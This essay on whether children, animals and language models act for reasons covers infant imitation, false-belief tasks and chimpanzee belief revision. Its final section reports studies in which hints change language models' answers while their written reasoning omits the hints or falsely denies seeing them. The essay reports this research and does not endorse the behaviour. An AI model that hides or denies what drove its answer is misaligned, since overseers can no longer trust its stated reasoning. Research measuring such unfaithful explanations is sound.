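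A different experiment found a similar age. Kenward, Folke and colleagues (2009), in *Goal directedness and decision making in infants*, taught children to press a button to get an object out of a box, then made the object more attractive instead of less. When the object later disappeared, 24-month-olds who had come to value it more were more likely to press the button to try to get it back, but 14- and 19-month-olds were not.

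Two is also roughly the age at which children begin to talk about what they want. A lingualist could suggest that children start to act on reasons because they acquire words for them. But rats pass the test without any words, so passing it can't require language in general. Younger children may fail because they forget which picture played which series, or because they don't combine what they remember with what they now want. Words might still help children with this, much as Hurley thought numerals helped Sheba.

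Being able to talk does not guarantee success either. Psychologists later gave a version of the same game to 42 children aged three and four in the Cambridge area. Touching a red or a green butterfly played an 11-second clip, with a different series for each butterfly. Half of the children could always choose between the two butterflies, while the other half saw one at a time. All of them earned about ten clips from each series. The experimenters then played three clips from one series five times over and brought both butterflies back for a minute, but touching them no longer played anything. The children who had been able to choose now preferred the butterfly for the other series, while those who had seen one butterfly at a time touched both at about the same rate.

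Children of this age can easily say "I've already seen that one", but the second group still touched the butterfly for it. They may not have learned how much difference touching it made, because they had never seen what happened when a butterfly was there and they touched something else. Whatever the cause, their touching was more like a rat's habit than like its early lever pressing, even though these children could speak.

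### What babies do before they can choose between cartoons

Younger infants fail the devaluation test, but they may still do more than react to things. In one well-known experiment, psychologists tied a ribbon from a baby's leg to a mobile, so that kicking made the mobile move. The babies kicked more, and even harder when the ribbon came off. They may have been trying to get the mobile moving again, but Bednarski and colleagues point out that the extra kicking was not limited to the leg that had worn the ribbon, so it may just have been frustration.

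They therefore looked for control of eye movements, because babies are better at moving their eyes. They showed 45 infants aged six to ten months a picture with two toys or animals in opposite corners, sometimes the top left and bottom right and sometimes the other two. A plain coloured surface then covered the picture, and an eye tracker removed a small square of the cover wherever the infant looked. The infants looked more at the corners where the toys were hidden, and more so in the second half of this phase. When the experimenters secretly stopped the cover from disappearing, the infants kept looking at those corners.

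Parts of a toy that were already showing might have drawn the infants' eyes, so for the final phase the experimenters counted only looks at places that were still covered. They found the same preference, and they conclude that infants can be considered agents by six months. This is reasonable if an agent is a creature that can direct its movements to suit changing circumstances. But the experimenters changed only where the toys were, not how much the infants wanted to see them. By Hurley's standard, this is evidence that the infants could vary the means, but not that the means and the end worked together. Bednarski and colleagues suggest showing the same toys repeatedly until the infants get bored with them, which would be a devaluation test suitable for six-month-olds.

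### The adult who used her head

The best-known evidence that infants consider reasons comes from an experiment in the 1980s, in which Andrew Meltzoff let 14-month-olds watch an adult bend forward and switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. A week later, two-thirds of them did the same. No infant who hadn't seen her do this tried it.

This is odd, because it is easier to press a lamp with a hand. György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király wondered whether the infants had noticed that the adult could have used her hands and had chosen not to. In their 2002 study, some infants saw her with her hands free, while others saw her pretend to be cold and hold a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, 69 per cent of the 13 infants who had seen her hands free pressed the lamp with their heads, compared with 21 per cent of the 14 who had seen her holding the blanket.

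Gergely, Bekkering and Király argue in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* that infants copy a new way of doing something only if they see it as the most rational one available. If the adult's hands were free, there must have been some advantage in using her head, so it was worth copying. If she was holding a blanket, she had no better option, but the infant could use its free hands instead.

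All the infants in both groups also touched the lamp with their hands, which fits this interpretation less well than the percentages do. An infant who had concluded that the head was the best means would have had little reason to use their hands. Gergely and his colleagues attributed the hand touches to an automatic tendency to reach for things. In *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) give a more modest account of the infants' supposed reasoning, in which the infants tried the head to explore what its benefit might be. On that account, the infants would have been curious about the adult's reason without being convinced by it.

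#### Hands, blankets and buttons

Paulus (2012) writes that psychologists had spent almost a century asking whether infants' imitation was inborn or learned, and which fairly basic mechanisms produced it. He and several colleagues, including Bekkering from the original study, proposed one such mechanism. An infant has to rest her hands on the table when she bends down to a lamp. An adult whose hands were free rested them there too, so the infant could match that movement to one of her own, but she couldn't do so when the adult was holding the blanket.

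To test this, they fastened the blanket with a large red button, which left the adult's hands free but hidden. Fewer infants copied her than in the ordinary hands-free version, although she had no need to use her head. In another test, the adult held a soft ball in each hand, and many infants copied her even though her hands were occupied. We would expect the opposite results if infants were considering whether she could have used her hands.

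Buttelmann and Zmyj reply that 14-month-olds may not know what a button does. An infant who saw no hands might reasonably have thought that the adult was holding the blanket from inside. They have more trouble explaining a version in which the adult first pressed the lamp with her hand, without effect, and then lit it with her head. An infant looking for the best way to light the lamp should have copied her, but few did. Buttelmann and Zmyj answer that the lamp was switched off when the infants received it, so an infant who tried it by hand first might have thought it was broken. They may be right, but their defence needs a new assumption about what the infants noticed for almost every version of the experiment.

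Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) raised a different objection in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*. They suggested that a woman wrapped up to the neck in a blanket was a strange sight, and that infants who stared at the blanket took in less of what she did with her head. They first repeated the original experiment, but gave the infants the lamp straight away instead of a week later. They found much the same difference, with ten of 14 infants copying the adult when her hands were free and four of 14 when she was holding the blanket.

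For another 15 infants, the adult put on the blanket at the start of a five-minute warm-up and kicked a ball to the infant because she could not use her hands. If infants understood that the blanket limited what she could do, the warm-up should have made this even clearer. Yet 11 of the 15 used their heads, about as many as when her hands had been free. It seems that once they were used to the blanket, they could attend to the lamp.

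The motor explanation doesn't easily account for this result either, because the adult's hands were still under the blanket, away from the table. But the evidence for distraction is weaker in a fourth version, where the experimenters left the adult's hands free and put two red smiley faces on the table as a distraction. Eight of 15 infants copied her, fewer than without the smileys, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

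Researchers do not always find the original difference. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (2017) reports a test in which 10 of 20 children copied an adult whose hands were covered, and 4 of 10 copied one whose hands were visible. A test with only ten children in one group could easily miss a real difference, but this result does not support the idea that infants weigh the adult's reasons. The blanket did affect what infants did in at least two laboratories. Beisert and colleagues' warm-up is the best evidence about why, and it suggests that the blanket affected infants' attention rather than their judgment of the adult's reasons.

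### Having a reason and seeing someone else's

Even if Gergely and his colleagues are right, the lamp experiment mainly tests whether infants can recognise another person's reason, whereas the cartoon experiment tests whether children act for reasons of their own. An infant who thinks "she used her head because she was holding the blanket" would be explaining what another person did. A child can avoid a picture because it plays a dull cartoon without thinking about anybody else, just as a rat can stop pressing for food it no longer wants without being able to tell why another rat is pressing.

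It would also be surprising if infants could judge at 14 months whether an adult had chosen a sensible means, but did not adjust their own actions to what they wanted until about two. This is possible, since watching someone may be easier than remembering which picture plays which cartoon, but the gap in ages is another reason to be careful about the lamp experiment.

Recognising a reason may not require any understanding of minds, though. Gergely thinks that one-year-olds take what he calls the "teleological stance". They relate an action to the state it brings about and the obstacles in the way, and expect the action to be an efficient way of reaching that state. If he is right, infants could make sense of the lamp and the blanket without thinking about what the person believes or wants.

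### Where Max will look for his chocolate

The psychologist Josef Perner and the philosopher Johannes Roessler have developed a similar idea into an account of how young children explain actions. They start from a story psychologists often tell children. Max puts his chocolate in a drawer and goes out. While he is away, somebody moves it to a cupboard. When asked where Max will look for it when he comes back, most children under four say the cupboard.

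These children consistently say "the cupboard". A common explanation is that they don't yet understand that someone can have a false belief, but if they had no idea how to answer, they might be expected to guess, and to say "the drawer" about as often. Perner and Roessler think they choose the cupboard because they expect people to do what the facts give them good reason to do. Max wants chocolate, and the chocolate is in the cupboard, so that is where he should go.

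In its description of this research, the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) distinguishes objective reasons, which are facts, from subjective reasons, which are facts as the agent conceives them. The fact that the chocolate is in the cupboard is an objective reason to go to the cupboard. Max believes it is in the drawer, which gives him a subjective reason to go there.

Perner and Roessler say that young children explain actions by objective reasons alone. In *If teleology is the answer, what was the question?*, a critical discussion published by Cognition and Culture, the philosopher Pierre Jacob calls this stage "pure teleology" and the later stage, when children can use both kinds of reason, "teleology-in-perspective". Older children can still explain actions the way they did before, by imagining that the chocolate is still in the drawer and asking what Max would then have reason to do. So the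 account predicts that a child will usually give the same answer to "Where does Max think the chocolate is?" as to "Where would it be if nobody had moved it?"

Perner and Roessler's account suits objectivists, who take reasons to be facts. If by reasons we basically meant beliefs and desires, we would expect children to need the concept of belief before they could explain anything by reasons. On this account, children first explain what Max does by facts about the chocolate and the cupboard, and bring in beliefs when people make mistakes. The account also weakens Davidson's position, since a three-year-old would understand that Max has a reason to go to the cupboard before she fully understood what a belief is.

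This doesn't show that objectivism is true, because children could start with a mistaken idea of reasons and correct it later. Max's mistake is also as awkward for objectivists as Othello's. When older children learn to say that Max will go to the drawer because he thinks the chocolate is there, they seem to make the same concession that Keil found in Glock. An objectivist can reply that even then the child is thinking about where the chocolate would be, not about a state inside Max's head.

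Some psychologists also doubt that young children ignore beliefs. Cognition and Culture's *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?* discusses an experiment by Buttelmann and colleagues in which 18-month-olds saw a toy move from one box to another, then saw an adult trying to open the empty box. If the adult had watched the move, the toddlers helped her open the empty box. If she had been away, they tended to fetch the toy from the other box. Buttelmann and colleagues conclude that the toddlers knew what the adult believed.

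Priewasser, Perner and colleagues think that objective reasons can explain this too. Perhaps the toddlers only worked out what would be worth doing for the adult. An adult who saw where the toy went and still pulls at the empty box presumably wants something other than the toy, but one who has just come back may well want to go on playing with it. On this reading, a toddler needs to track who was in the room, but not what anyone believes. Either way, a child who can say very little helps someone by seeing what there is reason to do.

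### Learning to say "because"

Children begin to state reasons soon after they can put short sentences together. In a study published in 1979, Lois Hood and Lois Bloom recorded eight children between the ages of about two and three and a half. The children were already linking events with words such as "because" and "so", mostly to talk about what people wanted or were going to do, not about how physical things worked. Children this age often give reasons for things like wanting a biscuit or refusing a coat.

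Young children can also tell better reasons from worse ones. Hugo Mercier, Stéphane Bernard and Fabrice Clément (2014) asked children aged three to five to choose between two speakers who disagreed. One gave a proper argument for her opinion, and the other gave a circular one, repeating her opinion after "because". Even the three-year-olds preferred the opinion with the proper argument. When the choice was between a circular argument and no argument, the four- and five-year-olds favoured the circular one, but the three-year-olds did not. The older children may have learned that people who say "because" usually have a reason, a useful rule that doesn't require assessing what those people say.

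On one account of what speech adds, children learn to report reasons they were already acting on. Suppose a two-year-old avoids the picture that plays a dull cartoon. At three, she still avoids it, but now she says, "I've seen that one." She is giving the reason she already acted on at two. It would be strange if the cartoon's dullness became her reason only when she could put it into words. Glock would naturally hold this view, since he thinks we must have reasons before we can reflect on them.

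Children learn to state reasons partly from adults, who supply reasons for them by saying things like "You're cross because you're tired" or "You don't want that one, you've just seen it." A child can learn which answers adults accept before she can tell which of them is true of her. In the Cambridge game, a child who had seen one butterfly at a time might have said sincerely that she liked the other cartoon better, while touching both butterflies equally. She would have been wrong if she had given that preference as the reason for what she was touching.

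On the other account, speech gives children a new ability to assess reasons. A child who says "I've seen that one" may be told "No, this is a new one", and can then check, argue or change her mind. She can also ask whether having seen a cartoon is a good enough reason for not letting her brother watch it. Keil would say that she begins to act for reasons only at this point, because she couldn't previously treat anything as counting for or against what she does.

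A supporter of Glock can accept that children gain an important ability when they start to argue, and Keil can accept that the two-year-old avoided the dull cartoon. They disagree about whether she had a reason for avoiding it. If Keil says she didn't, he needs to explain why the same choice, based on the same memory and preference, is made for a reason at four but not at two. He could say that the four-year-old would give up the choice if someone showed her that it was a mistake. The two-year-old would give it up too, but only after seeing the new cartoon for herself, whereas the four-year-old can go back to the picture because of something her brother told her.

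## Chimpanzees that change their minds: responding to reasons as reasons

The four-year-old who goes back to a picture because her brother says it plays something new might refuse if she knew he liked to trick her. She would then be judging how good a reason his word gave her. Some philosophers accept that animals respond to facts but doubt that any animal can judge reasons in this way. They think a dog that sees the cat in the maple responds to where the cat is, but doesn't treat the cat's position as a reason to run there.

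*Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?* (Melis and Monsó, 2023) describes the missing ability in terms taken from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. A creature that reflects on its reasons picks out a piece of evidence as evidence and assesses it in thought. Suppose someone asks Bill why he thinks a railway strike will not go ahead, and he answers that he heard on the radio that the employers had accepted the workers' demands. He has picked out this news as relevant, and he understands that it makes a strike much less likely. People usually show this ability by answering such questions, so many philosophers, including Korsgaard and Matthew Boyle, connect it with being able to put reasons into words.

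Niederl and Virányi find two questions in Alvarez's version of the doubt: whether animals can grasp that a fact favours something, and what behaviour could show that they do. Glock could leave both questions open, because he thinks animals can act for reasons without reflecting on them. Melis and Monsó try to answer both, looking at what animals believe rather than what they do.

### Two ways to lose a belief

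Suppose Amy tells you it is raining, and you believe her. If you then look out of the window and see that it is dry, you have an *overriding defeater*, which is evidence that your belief is false. If you instead learn that Amy says it is raining whenever she wants to stay in, you have an *undermining defeater*, which weakens your reason for believing it is raining but gives you no reason to believe it is dry.

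An animal can respond to an overriding defeater without thinking about evidence. Melis and Monsó imagine a gazelle who sees no predators at a waterhole and takes drinking there to be safe. When something rustles in the bushes, she takes it to be unsafe and runs. She has to notice the rustle but not consider whether it is a good reason to change her mind.

Undermining defeaters seem to require more. Amy's wish to stay in isn't evidence about the weather, so it can change your belief about the weather only by changing how much you trust what she says. Melis and Monsó argue that a creature that responds properly to a source's unreliability must treat what the source provides as evidence and judge that this evidence is likely to mislead. Korsgaard requires both. Melis and Monsó think a creature could do both without language, because it would be judging a call or a pointing hand rather than one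 of its own thoughts.

They accept that an animal could also stop following an unreliable source without judging it unreliable, since it might just get fed up after finding enough empty boxes. So they would be more impressed by an animal that refused to follow the source the first time it encountered the source in a new context, while readily following a reliable source there. When they wrote, they knew of no published experiment designed to test whether animals respond to undermining defeaters.

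### The boxes on Ngamba Island

Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues came much closer to such a test in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025). They worked with chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island Chimpanzee Sanctuary in Uganda. According to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*, 15 to 23 animals took part in each of five experiments.

In the first experiment, a chimpanzee received a clue that food was in one of two boxes and chose a box, then received a clue pointing to the other box and chose again. The weak clue was a rattle when the experimenter shook a box, and the strong clue was the sight of food through a glass pane. In the second experiment, the weak clue was traces of food behind a box, and the strong clue was the rattle of peanuts in a plastic capsule. Because a rattle was the weaker clue in one experiment and the stronger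 clue in the other, a chimpanzee could not have done well in both by always trusting or always ignoring rattles. Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) adds that on some trials there was no second clue, and the animals received whatever was in the box they had chosen first. They could not tell in advance which choice would count, so they had reason to take the first one seriously.

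The researchers compared the chimpanzees' choices with a formal model of rational belief revision, which Projeto GAP describes as Bayesian. A Bayesian model specifies how much each clue should change the odds. Suppose, for illustration, that both boxes are equally likely to hold the food at first, that a weak clue doubles the odds for the box it points to, and that a strong clue multiplies them by eight. After a weak clue for the left box, the odds favour the left 2 to 1. A strong clue for the right box then shifts the odds to 4 to 1 for the right, so a rational chooser switches. If the strong clue comes first, the odds favour the right 8 to 1, and the weak clue only reduces them to the same 4 to 1, so a rational chooser stays with the right box.

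The chimpanzees followed this pattern. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, gives figures for what appear to be the same two experiments, with 15 animals. It compares the two orders using a statistic called chi-squared, which would exceed 3.84 in only about one experiment in 20 if the order made no difference. The statistic was 14.03 in the first experiment and 20.52 in the second. Following the latest clue or sticking to the first choice would have produced the same behaviour in both orders, so the chimpanzees were not just doing either.

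In *The evolution of rationality* (Krywko, 2025), Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, says he expects many other animals would pass these two tests. The other three tests were harder. In the third experiment, the chimpanzees had a strong clue for one box, a weak clue for another and no clue for a third. When the experimenter took away the box with the strong clue, they generally chose the one with the weak clue. If they had kept only the best clue in mind, they would have had nothing to help them choose between the remaining boxes.

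In the fourth experiment, the experimenter sometimes repeated a clue, for instance by shaking the same box again, and sometimes gave a new one, such as dropping a second piece of food into the box. The chimpanzees were more likely to change their minds when the clue was new. A box that has rattled once will probably rattle again whatever is in it, so a second shake should hardly change the odds that it contains food. An animal that just became more excited with every rattle would respond to both kinds of clue in the same way.

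#### The stone and the picture of an apple

The fifth experiment tested whether the chimpanzees responded to an undermining defeater. As Krywko describes it, a chimpanzee heard a rattle from one container and saw a trail of peanuts leading to another. It chose the one that rattled. The experimenter then took a stone out of that container, which suggested that the stone had made the noise, and the chimpanzee tended to switch to the other container.

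*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* describes what seems to be the same experiment in more detail, with 22 animals. For comparison, the experimenter sometimes revealed a leaf instead of a stone. A leaf does not rattle, so the chimpanzee still had a reason to expect food. In a visual version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed a screen that either had a picture of an apple glued to it or was transparent. The chimpanzees switched more often after seeing the stone or the picture than after seeing the leaf or the transparent screen (chi-squared = 16.27). The size of this effect did not differ reliably between the sound and visual versions.

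In the Bayesian model, the stone makes a rattle just as likely whether or not there is food in the box. The rattle had raised the odds that the food was in that box, but now it should no longer affect them. The odds should then depend only on the other clues, which in Krywko's description means the trail of peanuts.

Engelmann told Krywko that the chimpanzees followed the evidence in about 80 per cent of cases and that about 18 of 20 individuals showed the expected pattern. These figures are probably rough, since Krywko reports 20 animals in every experiment, which doesn't match 404 Media's count.

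Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees "metacognitively evaluate conflicting pieces of evidence within a reflective process". Metacognition usually means thinking about one's own thinking, but Melis and Monsó hold that an animal can assess evidence without doing this. A chimpanzee might judge that the rattle was misleading without thinking "I believed there was food in there."

### What an animal learns from being misled

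Niederl and Virányi sympathise with Melis and Monsó's idea, but they think the existing experiments cannot support it. They call this the *Acquisition Problem*. You normally find out that Amy is unreliable by believing her forecast of rain and then seeing that it is dry. Each disappointment is an overriding defeater, and after enough of them you may stop following her forecasts out of habit or irritation. Someone watching you could not tell whether you had judged her unreliable or had just been put off.

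Niederl and Virányi apply this to an experiment on dogs by Takaoka and colleagues, which Melis and Monsó had cited. An experimenter first pointed to the container with food, then sometimes pointed to an empty one, and finally pointed correctly again. In the last phase, the dogs tended not to follow the experimenter's pointing, but they did follow a new person's. Melis and Monsó thought the dogs might have judged the first person unreliable, but not the second. Niederl and Virányi reply that the dogs had repeatedly followed the first person's hand and found nothing, which could have broken the link between that hand and food. The dogs had no such history with the second person, and dogs generally follow pointing.

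Niederl and Virányi leave open whether the dogs judged the experimenter or merely had an association. Under Morgan's canon, we would prefer the second explanation because it credits the dogs with less. Niederl and Virányi instead rely on a principle from the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick, that we should prefer one explanation to another only if the evidence supports doing so, whichever is simpler.

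Vervet monkeys provide a slightly better case, because the call that misled them was different from the one they later ignored. Cheney and Seyfarth used hidden speakers to play one monkey's "wrr", a call that signals that another group is near, when there was no other group. The listeners soon took little notice of that monkey's wrrs. They also fairly quickly dismissed its "chutters", which signal an aggressive encounter with another group. Melis and Monsó point out that the monkeys only paid less attention to the chutters and did not ignore them from the start. Both calls also had the same voice, so the monkeys may have lost interest in the voice.

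The chimpanzees that chose grapes behind lenses are harder to assess. Melis and Monsó doubt that they had just learned to pick the smaller-looking grape, because chimpanzees find such rules very hard to learn, as Sheba did with the candy. Niederl and Virányi suggest that they may instead have learned to avoid the big-looking grape once it was in the box. That rule also requires turning down what looks like the better treat, but it may have been easier to learn because these chimpanzees received the grape they chose and could see that it was small, whereas Sheba lost the candy she pointed to.

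#### Whether the stone overrides or undermines

In a footnote, Niederl and Virányi suggest that "essentially the same complaint" arguably applies to the 2025 study. They say that its defeaters override the earlier evidence because they make it effectively irrelevant, rather than just casting doubt on it. This is puzzling, because evidence can become irrelevant without being overridden. If you discover that Amy tosses a coin to decide what to say about the weather, her report of rain becomes irrelevant, but you still have no evidence that it is dry. The stone also differs from the dogs' disappointments, because a chimpanzee can respond to it without having opened that box and found no food. Over many trials, though, it might learn that stones go with boxes that have no food, so its response to the first stone would be more informative than its average response.

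There is a better argument for their conclusion. The stone undermines the belief that there is food in the box, but it overrides the belief that food made the noise. A chimpanzee that believed food made the noise could see that a stone made it, and stop expecting food because it had lost the belief this expectation depended on. Throughout, it would be thinking about food, stones and noises, not about evidence. Melis (2026) allows for something like this in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*. On his account, a creature that cannot reflect should still give up a conclusion when it gets a reason to reject one of the premises.

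Melis and Monsó could answer that taking food to be the cause of a noise already amounts to treating the noise as evidence of food. Melis gives a related example, in which someone who has learned that leaving a teabag in for more than five minutes makes tea strong has a reason to expect strong tea when she forgets to take it out. Causes and evidence are closely connected in cases like this. But if understanding the cause is enough, an animal could respond to a reason as a reason whenever it understood what caused what, and the stone experiment would test for nothing more demanding than causal understanding.

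A chimpanzee might also have taken the stone as evidence that the box held no food, perhaps because it assumed that each box held only one thing. This is less likely because the leaf, which was also inedible, put the chimpanzees off less. But they may still have reasoned that the stone explained the noise and so was the only thing in the box.

To find out, an experimenter could let the chimpanzees choose between the box that had held the stone and a box they had no evidence about. If they think the stone only explains away the rattle, they should have no preference. If they take it to show that the first box has no food, they should choose the other. In the experiment as Krywko describes it, a trail of peanuts led to the other box, so a chimpanzee had a good reason to switch on either interpretation. Researchers could use the same kind of comparison with language models.

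### Unreliable strangers and opaque tunnels

Niederl and Virányi propose two experiments. In the first, an animal would learn that a source was unreliable without ever having been misled by it. People can learn this way. I can learn not to trust Amy's forecasts without getting wet if you warn me about her or I see you ignore them. An animal might likewise watch another animal refuse to follow a person's pointing, and then do the same when it first meets that person. Its own disappointments could not explain the refusal, because that person would never have misled it.

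The observer could still come to dislike the person without forming any opinion about the pointing. The evidence would be more convincing if an animal that ignored the person's pointing was still happy to take food from their hand.

Niederl and Virányi think that undermining defeaters are only one kind of *higher-order reason*. A higher-order reason is a fact that changes how strongly another fact favours a response. The second proposal uses a kind that doesn't involve unreliable evidence. Suppose an animal can fetch food through either a transparent tunnel or an opaque one. A tunnel's opacity is normally no reason to use it, but it becomes one when a competitor is watching, because the competitor can't see inside. The animal would learn about the food, the tunnels and the competitor in three separate phases, so it could not already have associated them with one another. The experimenters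 would then see which tunnel it chose the first time it faced all three together. Niederl and a colleague, Veit, have worked out a version for dogs.

Karg and colleagues had already done something similar with chimpanzees, as Melis and Monsó report. The chimpanzees had learned that one lid was opaque and that an identical-looking one was see-through from the other side. When they could steal food from a human competitor, they preferred the container with the opaque lid. They had to use what they knew about the lids to work out what the competitor could see.

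The tunnel experiment would be good evidence that a dog can put together facts it has learned separately, but it is less clear whether it would show that the dog responds to a reason as a reason. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed the lever less after they had learned, separately, that the pellets made them ill. The illness changed how strongly the fact that pressing brings pellets favoured pressing. On Niederl and Virányi's definition, these rats seem to have responded to a higher-order reason too. If so, either rats can do what Alvarez doubts any animal can, or an animal can respond to a higher-order reason without grasping that one fact favours another. A dog could choose the opaque tunnel simply because it expected to keep its food that way.

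*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports an experiment with 22 chimpanzees that comes close to the first proposal. Each chimpanzee chose a box, with or without evidence, and then saw a competitor choose the opposite one. It could tell whether the competitor had evidence without having to see that evidence itself. The chimpanzees changed their minds more often when they had no evidence and the competitor had strong evidence than when they had strong evidence and the competitor had none. If they took account of how well informed the competitor was, they were doing something rather like deciding whether to trust Amy, without needing a series of disappointments first.

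This result is weaker than the others. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about four times in 100, compared with less than once in 1,000 for the stone experiment. The comparison also changes both the chimpanzee's own evidence and the competitor's knowledge, and a chimpanzee with no evidence of its own may be more willing to switch regardless of what the competitor knows. It would be more informative to compare two groups that both lacked evidence, one with an informed competitor and one with an uninformed competitor.

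### When an animal or a child fails

Two-year-old children, dogs and pigs have failed a test much like the one Melis and Monsó described. In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey and colleagues let them watch two informants indicate which of two screens hid a reward. One informant was always right and the other was right half the time. The informants then began to use a new action to indicate a screen. If the children and animals had concluded that one informant was unreliable, they should have been less willing to follow that informant's new action. Neither the children nor the animals distinguished between the informants in this way. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* reports that adults do respond selectively to unreliability.

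The failures are not conclusive, even about whether the children and animals could judge sources. With only two screens, an informant who is right half the time is no worse than a guess, so a child who distrusted the informant but had no other evidence would lose nothing by following them. The children and animals also had to remember who had misled them, and to see that the new action was another attempt to show them the reward.

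Even if two-year-olds really couldn't judge the informants, it wouldn't follow that they never act for reasons. The two-year-old who avoids the picture that plays a dull cartoon doesn't need an opinion about anyone's reliability. Someone can insist that acting for a reason requires her to take the cartoon's dullness to count in favour of avoiding the picture, but her failure with the informants gives us no grounds for accepting that requirement.

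Melis argues against setting the requirement too high, because even people must sometimes appreciate that their evidence supports something without having a belief about the support. The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that to infer something, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this. If taking them to support it meant having a further belief, "these premises support this conclusion", that belief would be one more premise. The thinker would then need another belief that the enlarged set of premises supported the conclusion, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll pointed out this regress in 1895.

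Melis suggests that feelings may guide an animal's reasoning. In some experiments, people and animals learn to pick one symbol when a pattern on a screen is dense and another when it is sparse. They lose time when they make a mistake. When they can also choose a third symbol that skips the trial, they mostly use it for borderline patterns. Melis thinks an animal may skip these trials because it feels unsure, without thinking that its evidence is poor. A similar feeling could make an animal readier to draw one conclusion than another.

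If he is right, an animal could have some sense that its evidence was good or bad and still fail every test that required it to judge a source. Korsgaard and Boyle could deny that this feeling amounts to treating evidence as evidence, since the animal could not identify what made it unsure. But people often can't identify what makes them unsure either. Someone may hesitate over a stranger's directions, ask a second person, and only later realise that they hesitated because the stranger had glanced at a map of a different town.

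## Language models explaining choices whose cause is known

We can't check someone's explanation of a choice unless we already know what caused the choice. Experimenters can solve this by causing a choice themselves, asking for an explanation, and seeing whether it mentions the cause. With language models, this method has produced two sets of results that seem to conflict. When experimenters slip a hint into a question, the models often leave it out of their explanations. But models trained to weigh things in certain proportions can report those proportions fairly accurately.

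### People explaining choices they did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published an experiment in which 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Each person judged 15 pairs, and for three of these the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph they had not chosen. People noticed about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. Including people who said afterwards that something had seemed wrong raises the figure to no more than 26 per cent.

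Most people therefore explained a choice they had not made. One said he liked earrings, but the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any, so earrings can't have been his reason for choosing her. Johansson and Hall call the failure to notice the swap *choice blindness*.

The swaps show that people can make up a reason without realising it, but they don't show how often people do so when nobody has tricked them. The trick gave people false evidence about what they had chosen, and they had little cause to doubt it. If someone forged an entry in your diary saying that you went to Leeds last March, you might come up with a reason for the trip, but you could still be right about why you took your real trips.

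Other psychologists have asked people how much weight they give to different features of their options, then compared the answers with the weights inferred from their choices. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, cite some studies in which people reported their weights well and others in which they reported them badly. The highest correlation they know of between reported and actual weights is about 0.80, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match. So people can report what they weigh quite accurately, even though they can also fluently explain a choice they never made.

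### Hints that change a model's answer

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran this kind of test on language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models multiple-choice questions and added something to the prompt that favoured one answer. For example, the prompt might begin with several solved questions whose answer was always the first option, or it might attribute an answer to an authority. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these additions systematically changed the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their written reasoning.

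Johansson and Hall misled people about what they had chosen. Turpin and colleagues instead used a hint to change the choice itself, so they could compare a model's answers to the same question with and without the hint. If the answer changes to the option the hint favours, the hint very probably caused the change.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave six kinds of hint to reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. When a hint influenced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, the figure was 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space does not seem to explain the omissions.

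These percentages are *disclosure rates*. The disclosure rate is the share of the answers changed by the hint whose explanation mentions the hint:

disclosure rate = changed answers whose explanation mentions the hint ÷ all answers the hint changed

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, then answers them again, each with a hint that points to a wrong option. It keeps its answer on 70 questions, switches to an option other than the hinted one on 10, and switches to the hinted option on 20. If its explanations for five of those 20 answers mention the hint, the disclosure rate is 5 ÷ 20, or 25 per cent. Explanations for the other 80 answers don't count, even if some mention the hint to reject it.

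The disclosure rate can rise without the model mentioning more hints. Suppose hints change only eight of a later model's answers, and four of the explanations mention the hint. Its disclosure rate is 50 per cent, although it mentioned fewer hints than the earlier model. The main improvement is that hints now change four answers without being mentioned, down from 15.

Chance can also distort the rate, because models sometimes answer the same question differently when asked twice. If four of the first model's 20 switches would have happened without the hint, it was correct to leave the hint out of those four explanations, and the rate should be 5 out of 16, or about 31 per cent. Young tried to limit this effect by setting the models to choose the most likely continuation at each step instead of picking partly at random.

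*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions earlier work in which reasoning models used a hint to answer a question while writing that they saw no hints in it. That denial is a false statement about the question, so we can't excuse it as brevity, as we might if the models had only left the hint out.

### Whether disclosure has risen

Young tested 12 *open-weight* reasoning models, which anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions, using six kinds of hint that always pointed to a wrong answer. One was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another was a claim that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Three others presented the answer as part of the question's data, as the one an automatic grading program would mark correct, or as something that somebody had got from the answer key without permission. The sixth moved the answer to the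 top of the list of options.

Young could assess 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them, much more often than in Chen and colleagues' study. Rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often than smaller ones.

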